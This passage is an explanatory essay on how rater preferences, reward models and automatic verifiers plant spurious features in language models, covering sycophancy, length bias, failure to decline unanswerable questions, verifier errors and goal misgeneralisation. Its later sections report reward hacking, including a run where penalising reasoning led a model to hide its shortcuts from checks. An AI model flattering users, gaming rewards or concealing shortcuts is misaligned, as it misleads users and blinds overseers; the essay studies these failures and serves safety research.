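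The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

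Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly tested the model against the same signal used to train it. Judging by OpenAI's account, training on these ratings likely contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't report the effect of each change separately, so it's unclear by how much.

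Developers can pay raters instead, but the choice of raters and setting still matters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues compared seven datasets and found that some contained opposite preferences. Among Chatbot Arena's visitors, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic paid crowdworkers, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance by 14 points.

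These gaps probably depend more on the setting than on the raters' backgrounds. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by the rater-recruitment company Prolific, found that demographics explained only about 1% of how people judged answers. If that holds elsewhere, a demographically balanced panel won't by itself make ratings from one setting valid in another.

### Which answers people compare

Raters can express a preference only about features on which the two answers differ. Movva and colleagues call these a dataset's "measurable preferences", and they depend on how developers produce the answers. The answers in the PRISM dataset came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries, used a single model prompted to give four answers reflecting different values, and these differed more in content. People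 in both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, argues that ordinary answers from language models are too alike to reveal even common human preferences. This is an extreme form of the spectrum problem. If both answers in a dataset always express secular values, the ratings can't show whether people would prefer a traditional answer, just as a medical study with no mild cases can't show how well a test detects them.

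Deliberately varying the answers that raters compare can also plant proxy features. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Raters were unlikely to be hostile to the subject, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these ratings might learn to penalise any answer that stresses sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

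### What a rater can check

Raters can easily check whether a poem has 14 lines, but not whether an unfamiliar medical claim is true. If they can't look it up, they have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had crowdworkers compare two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. One answer agreed with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

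The reward model behind Claude 2, a language model from 2023, had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above an explained correction 45% of the time, and above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. These results probably overstate how often such mistakes happened in practice, because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each false answer.

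Such a dataset includes every rater's choice, whether or not the rater checked the answer, so the bias is closer to differential than to partial verification bias, especially if an answer's style affects whether raters check it. Suppose raters see 1,000 confident answers and 1,000 hesitant ones, and 20% of each are wrong. They look up 80% of the hesitant answers but only 20% of the confident ones, and accept the rest. They will find errors in 16% of the hesitant answers and 4% of the confident ones, so a confident tone will seem like a sign of accuracy.

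No study cited here measured how often raters look things up, but some ratings fit this pattern. In HH-RLHF, raters were 14 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Movva and colleagues point out that raters may just have wanted a direct answer, but a model trained on their choices could still learn not to express its uncertainty.

### Length

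Answer length was one of the first planted features researchers suspected in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets that all slightly favoured longer answers, then balanced each dataset so that longer and shorter answers won equally often.

| Dataset | Who or what chose the better answer | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
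|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | Users' upvotes | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | The instructions used to generate the answers | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

A slight skew towards long answers in the data had become a strong preference in the reward models. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on data balanced for length did little better than chance, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues also trained a language model using a reward based only on length. Its answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a language model trained with the ordinary reward model. However, other language models judged these comparisons and may themselves have favoured long answers.

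RLCD is a useful comparison because no person rated its answers. A program prompted a model to write a good answer and a bad one and labelled them accordingly, so the preference for length can't have come from a rater's taste. Balancing the data hardly reduced this preference, which may still reflect a real tendency for helpful answers to be longer.

### Experiments that separate taste from selection

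Balancing a dataset can remove a link between length and ratings without showing where the link came from. A better test is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and ask new raters which version they prefer. If the reward model scores the changed version higher but the raters don't prefer it, the model has learned something other than their preferences.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions, and three people judged each pair of answers. The study compared these judgments with the scores of four reward models and examined 2,500 pairs from their training data.

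Across the five features, having more of the feature was slightly unpopular with people (an average correlation of −0.12) but popular with a reward model (+0.36). The features differed a lot, however:

- **Lists.** In the training data, an answer with a list beat one without it 65.5% of the time. People also liked lists in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of them. This is mostly real taste.
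- **Jargon.** Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training data when the other answer had none. Once the rest of the answer stayed the same, people liked jargon less, while the reward models still favoured it. They disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs, which is what one would expect of a planted feature.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people in more than half of these pairs too. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong.

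The people who judged the rewritten answers weren't the ones who had labelled the training data, so some of the disagreement could come from differences in taste. The rewriting may also have exaggerated features beyond what people normally see.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people ask for with what they reward, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in PRISM. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had written that they wanted shorter answers, even if they had said so in a previous conversation. It counted for more among people who wanted longer ones. A pure artefact of selection wouldn't vary with people's stated wishes in this way, so the preference for length is at least partly real.

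A feature that most raters really do prefer can still be wrong for many users. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters were 48 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it was written in paragraphs instead of bullet points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a language model trained with a reward model that pools everyone's ratings will give those people lists.

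Formatting habits can also spread without being rewarded. *CharacterFlywheel* removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, but the average number in the language model's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The paper suggests that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An increase in a feature after training therefore does not by itself show that raters or a reward model favoured it.

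*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should build this kind of control into data collection by deliberately varying the relevant factors instead of passively gathering ratings.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

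Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points among Community Alignment's raters, but it reached 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 10.6 among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

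A reward model can learn to favour agreement even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. If the user is right in 900 pairs and raters always choose the correct answer, the agreeing answer will win 90% of the time. A reward model that can't tell whether the user is right will learn to favour agreement, and will score the wrong answer higher in all 100 pairs where the user is mistaken. This is a spectrum problem, since the data contain too few mistaken users.

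Selection of this kind can't explain why raters would favour agreement with false claims. On invalid moral claims and claims about other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the user, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors apparently liked being told they were right, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

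Replacing human raters with AI judges may increase the bias toward flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models chose the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

It is still unclear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

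This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, at least in small models. But larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so ratings could have had an indirect effect that the study couldn't detect. For one of the three models, OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came in the final stage, which rewarded answers for passing automatic checks.

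## Which arise in reinforcement learning with automatic checking?

People can't reliably rate answers that they can't check, but for some tasks a program can check them. It can compare a maths answer to a known solution, or run code on test inputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model makes many attempts at these tasks, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The reward then doesn't depend on raters' tastes or on a reward model that imitates them. But developers still choose the tasks, and the verifier can be wrong.

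### From task to reward

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes a complete training pipeline for a model that operates ordinary computer programs. One AI agent sets up a working computer with the files a task needs and produces an example of the finished work. A second agent writes the verifier from the task description and the result, without seeing how the first agent produced that result. The verifier must reject the computer's starting state and accept the finished example. The pipeline discards tasks if the verifier can't inspect the files or settings that would show whether the work was done.

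The developers then test each verifier in two ways. To check for poor specificity, they change a correct result so that it is wrong but still plausible, which the verifier should reject. To check for poor sensitivity, they produce a different correct result, which it should accept. Tasks that fail go back for repair.

The model makes several attempts at each task, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest version of the method, training subtracts the task's average reward from each attempt's reward. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the developers leave it out.

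Setup effort also affects which tasks exist. *UI-Mate* warns that large-scale production favours tasks that are easy to set up, so short tasks in a single program pile up while long ones that involve several programs remain scarce. The team counts the tasks that exercise each skill and generates more for skills that have few.

### Is the choice of checkable tasks verification bias?

RLVR uses only tasks that have a reference standard. This selection is closer to referral bias, which arises before anyone is tested, than to partial verification bias, which arises when the result of the index test affects who gets the reference standard. In RLVR, the counterpart of the test result is the model's attempt, and developers decide which tasks are checkable before the model attempts any of them. Once a task is in the training set, the same verifier checks every attempt at it.

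If developers leave out a whole kind of task, such as essays, the remaining tasks can still teach a model the right rule for similar tasks, but they can't show how well that rule works for essays. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Training mainly on checkable tasks would probably produce such a gap, but it is an inference that it explains this one. Open-ended tasks may also be harder to learn for other reasons, and progress on them is harder to measure.

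Selection does more damage when it depends on what the right response would be. A verifier that compares answers with a known solution can't check problems that have none, so developers leave those problems out. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 900 have an answer and 100 lack a necessary fact. The right response to those 100 is to point out that something is missing. If developers train only on the 900, the selection ratio in the odds formula is infinite for every question, and being asked a question perfectly predicts, in the training data, that an answer exists.

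This is selection on the target alone. Developers can normally correct for it by weighting each class to match how common it really is, but here one class has no examples left to weight. The appendicitis study had a similar gap, because it included only children who had the operation.

The usual scoring makes the problem worse. A response of "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. If every problem in the dataset is answerable, declining to answer never scores better than guessing.

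### What happens to "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with known answers, then gave them problems that had no answer. Every question came with an invitation to reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. On all three test sets, all four models declined less often after training.

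The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded the models for declining to answer those. They had another model, o3-mini, make the unanswerable problems by editing ordinary ones. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The edited version leaves out that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After the mixed training, the same model replied that it didn't know.

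| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Contest accuracy, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Three of the four models learned to decline unanswerable problems. The smallest needed more of them, and its refusal rate rose to about 90% when they made up 30% of the training data. People wrote the word problems in this test, so the models weren't just recognising o3-mini's editing style.

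The contest in the last two columns had only 40 problems and showed the largest losses. On the other four maths tests, accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points. Part of the loss may come from the scoring. If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, declining earns 0.1 on average, while answering earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving a problem that has an answer. Declining therefore scores better when that chance is below about 11%, so the mixture rewards a model for declining problems it would occasionally solve. The labels were also imperfect, since about 13% of the o3-mini edits that the researchers sampled had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

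Shi and colleagues also report that the training carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of a set of unanswerable ones, up from 1%. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but their tests can't establish that because all the answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that declined every factual question, answerable or not, would have scored even higher.

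Other studies also find that reasoning models decline to answer too rarely, but they differ on how much RLVR contributes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One is about how much of a drug to give a dog, where the dose depends on the dog's weight but no weight is given. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. But both learned to reason by imitating reasoning written by other models, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of automatic checking.

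Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during training on example answers and on preferences, then got worse in the RLVR stage. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already fallen sharply during training on example answers, perhaps because those examples included few such questions.

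Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered.

| Model | Type of training | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary instruction training | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary instruction training | 2,492 |
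| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Examples of reasoning | 76 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | Reinforcement learning | 63 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen models answered different sets of questions, so only comparisons within each family are valid. In the Qwen family, examples of reasoning alone eliminated nearly all unanswered questions. But DeepSeek-R1 had written those examples, so its reinforcement learning may have affected the Qwen model indirectly, much as ratings may influence a new model through example answers. Answering more questions also came with some improvements. On questions that both DeepSeek models attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time and V3 27.5%, and R1's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

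The models may still recognise an impossible question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but then fail to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that models expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of their final answers. This would help explain why Shi and colleagues could restore the habit of declining so quickly in some models, often within 50 rounds of training. Because the remedy takes little training, current models may have less of this problem than those from 2024 and 2025.

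The wording of some tasks discourages an agent from declining. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 tasks that depend on private rules, such as a company's own definition of a measurement. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its attempts when it had the rules and none when it didn't. The instructions tell an agent without the rules to follow common conventions, so that it submits a checkable answer instead of declining. This is reasonable for measuring how much the rules matter, and the researchers didn't train a model on the tasks. But an employee without the rules ought to ask for them, and a verifier that only compares answers can't reward asking.

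### Keeping the tasks in the middle

The next selection depends on how often the model succeeds. Tian and colleagues note that developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves, and they compare this to dropping exam questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong. If the model solves a task with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of a mixed result is:

P(kept) = 1 − p<sup>n</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

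With eight attempts, a task the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 34% for a task it solves 5% of the time, and to 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

Pass-rate filtering reverses the classic spectrum error. It keeps tasks with middling pass rates and drops both extremes, whereas the first study of CEA left out the difficult cases. The filtering probably does less harm, because a model can still learn from a task it sometimes fails, while a network that never sees heart failure patients can do well enough with the crude rule that white lungs mean pneumonia.

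The filter is weak because it counts accepted attempts, which aren't always correct. Suppose developers have 1,000 tasks. In each row of the table below, 5% of the tasks have a lenient verifier that accepts a wrong answer the model sometimes gives. Another 5% have a strict verifier that rejects some correct answers, perhaps because of how the model wrote them.

| True ability of the model | Tasks | With a faulty verifier | Tasks kept | Kept with a faulty verifier |
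|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the task | 400 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sometimes solves it | 200 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Never solves it | 400 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 240 | 60 (25%) |

The filter correctly drops most of the tasks that are too easy or too hard. But it keeps easy tasks with strict verifiers and impossible tasks with lenient ones, because both appear to be of medium difficulty. Filtering therefore raises the share of faulty verifiers from 10% to 25%. In 40 of the 240 remaining tasks, the verifier's mistakes are the only reason some attempts earn a reward and others don't. In 20 of those, every rewarded answer is wrong. A model could learn from such tasks that a certain way of writing an answer is part of being correct.

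No study cited here measured this effect in real training, and its size depends on how common the faults are. The two tests that *UI-Mate* applies to each verifier should catch many of these faults before the filter runs.

Pass-rate filtering also removes any unanswerable problems that got through the earlier selection. If the verifier expects a solution, no attempt can succeed and the pass rate is zero. If developers reward declining instead, the filter removes the problem once the model declines every time, so the problem no longer helps to maintain that habit. The model has solved every remaining problem at least once, so it could learn that persistence always works, which is a poor rule when a user asks for something impossible.

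### Why a rare mistake can take over

The verifier serves as the reference standard in RLVR, so its mistakes correspond to those of an imperfect reference standard in medicine. A model trained on the whooping cough cultures would have learned from 19 wrong labels, but training would not have added more. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own next batch of examples, so a mistake that the verifier rewards becomes more common in the data.

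Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers 80% of the time but accepts one particular kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. At first, 1% of the model's attempts are of that kind and the other 99% are correct. Suppose also that each update multiplies the odds of one kind of answer relative to another by the exponential of the difference in their average rewards. Here the difference is 0.15, so the odds of a wrong answer grow by a factor of e<sup>0.15</sup>, or about 1.16, each time:

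odds of a wrong answer after n updates = (1/99) × e<sup>0.15n</sup>

The odds reach 1 when n = ln(99) / 0.15, which is about 30.6. Wrong answers therefore overtake correct ones at the 31st update.

| Updates | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 81% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| 31 | 49% | 51% | 88% |
| 40 | 20% | 80% | 92% |
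| 60 | 1% | 99% | 95% |

The last column is the reward that developers see, and it rises throughout. In a fixed dataset, the wrong answers would still make up 1% of the examples after 60 updates.

This is the main difference from medicine. A patient's disease doesn't change in response to the test, although hospitals do change whom they refer once a test is in use. A medical model's predictions also can't affect its training until the hospital gathers new data, whereas in RLVR the model's outputs affect its training at every update.

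Real training is less regular than this. The number of updates depends on the size of each step. With a gap in acceptance of 0.01 instead of 0.15, the takeover would need about 460 updates. A wrong answer that the model never produces can't spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace assumed rates like these.

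The example also depends on the verifier rejecting some correct answers. If it accepted them all, no wrong answer could earn a higher average reward than a correct one, and under this simple rule the odds would never rise above 1 to 99. A verifier that is too strict can therefore help a wrong answer spread, even if developers made it strict to keep wrong answers out.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

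In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that wrong answers the verifier accepts can spread even if it never rejects a correct one. This happens because a model doesn't learn each kind of answer separately, so an update that makes one kind more likely also changes how likely the others are.

Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of attempts that are correct is then p(1 − q). When p rises, this share goes up, and when q rises, it goes down. Correctness falls while reward rises if

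p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

for a small step of training. If acceptance rises from 50% to 52% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 24%, correct answers fall from 40% of attempts to 39.5%.

Two things determine whether q grows. First, training strengthens accepted answers in proportion to how common they are, so the push towards accepted wrong answers gets stronger as their share increases. Second, the changes that move a model from rejected answers towards correct ones may also move it even further towards accepted mistakes, or away from them. The second effect can be strong enough to cancel the first.

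In the researchers' simulations, the results depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When it was 10%, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the 30% run, the share of accepted answers that were wrong grew as the acceptance rate rose, so a developer who stopped early and looked only at reward and correctness would have missed the problem.

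They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on an artificial task with a verifier that checked only part of each answer. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to encourage mistakes and had included many mistakes that the verifier accepted in the model's earlier training, so this result shows that such a collapse can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

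### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't detect the mistakes a verifier has accepted from the record of the training run alone, however detailed it is. Suppose a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 attempts. All 900 could be correct, or 300 of them could be wrong in a way that the verifier can't detect. The questions, answers, rewards and updates are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these will give the same result for both.

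A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still can't tell from the record which ones. An automatic adjustment based on the record can't guarantee fewer mistakes without also losing correct answers, because two cases can have the same record, and an adjustment that helps in one would do harm in the other. More data from the same verifier don't help, for the same reason that more X-rays from the same pathway don't expose an irrelevant mark.

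These are limits on what a developer can learn without outside knowledge. Someone who understands the task can read an accepted answer and see that it is wrong, but they are then using a second reference standard. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit.

The method uses the mistakes found by auditing accepted answers to adjust each update, making those mistakes less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. If every accepted answer is either correct or mistaken, fewer mistakes among the same number of accepted answers means more correct ones. On the artificial task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on the test questions from 2.2% to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

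Real audits would probably achieve less, because these audits were always right and the mistakes were all of one type. Checking a quarter of all accepted answers would also be a lot of work for people. Still, the result fits the medical evidence that a random sample of checks can be more useful than many checks on cases chosen for another reason.

The audits cover only accepted answers, which is partial verification. They can measure how often an accepted answer is right, but not how many correct answers the verifier rejects. Moya and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the verifier rejects no correct answers. In the 31-update example, auditors who checked only accepted answers would find the wrong ones but would miss that they were spreading because the verifier rejected a fifth of the correct answers. To find that out, they would also need to check some rejected answers.

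### A penalty on what the model wrote

When a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, developers often call this cheating or reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to do this on complex tasks. Such comparisons depend on how well researchers can detect shortcuts, and some training makes shortcuts harder to detect.

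Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

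If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In the training run, the checks detected a shortcut only when the model mentioned it, and they treated all other outputs as free of shortcuts. Each penalty made the model less likely to mention a shortcut the next time, so the checks increased the share of shortcuts that they missed.

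A comparison run supports this explanation. When the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is only one small run, and the results may not hold for other models or penalties.

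## Which planted features does the medical list leave out?

The medical list covers biases that arise when someone chooses among existing cases or checks some more carefully than others. A patient, for example, is ill or healthy before any study begins. But people and programs also make training examples from scratch, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many of its own. The way these examples are made can plant a feature even if nobody leaves anything out and every label is correct.

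### Sentences written to order

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is definitely true, definitely false or neither, given that another sentence (the premise) is true. In 2015 researchers built a large dataset for this task, called SNLI, by giving crowdworkers a photo caption and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises that the task is supposed to require. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time on SNLI, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

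The classifier could do this because the workers wrote each kind of sentence in predictable ways. To write a true sentence, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". To write one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. To contradict the caption, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. Even the word "cat" suggested a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

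The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example described two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", and the uncertain one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Models that read both sentences seem to have used the same clues. One of the better models of the time labelled 86.5% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, but only 72.7% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the model's reliance on the workers' habits may not account for the whole gap.

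Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts, and other datasets besides SNLI have them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) notes that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the problem worse. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training captions, then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone.

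| Who wrote the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The researchers agreed with 94% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, slightly more than for the crowdworkers' labels. But GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total it wrote. A single model tends to repeat the same patterns, whereas habits vary among crowdworkers. A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' sentences also scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences but only 72% on new ones by the crowdworkers, so GPT-4 apparently shared some of their habits and followed them more regularly. Current models are far more advanced than these and may write more varied sentences.

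### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents, programs that learn to act, can cope with levels they weren't trained on. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want, with different obstacles in each, but the coin is always at the far right.

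In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

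The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. It plots the failure rates without giving the numbers, but *CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a replication, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way, so an agent can get it without seeking it. The replication's agent ran straight past coins that were out of its way, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

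"Run to the end" could mean running to the right or running to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it reached one. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those values. The same training run had therefore produced two proxies for the coin, running to the right in the agent's behavior and the wall in the critic's estimates.

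Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often in the tests, and a larger share helped further. The baseline figure suggests that running right picks up about 55% of such coins by accident. If so, an agent that ignored coins would have missed a reward in only about 1% of its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was also enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

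A little variety in the training data isn't always enough to stop a model from relying on a planted feature. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

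The proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly either. In a third game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent usually lacked keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

None of the medical biases describes what went wrong in CoinRun, where the designers built the levels to vary but always put the coin at the end. The reward was always correct, so there was no verification problem. Nobody had removed levels with the coin elsewhere, because the program never made any.

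These are small agents in simple games, and the experiments are several years old. But developers now build many artificial tasks for language models, and any detail they keep constant could become a proxy in the same way.

### Answers written by another model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is an efficient way to pass on skills, and the teacher can smooth out errors in the original data. But *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors no matter how much data it gets. The errors can also get worse in the student. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), students often relied on irrelevant features more than their teachers did.

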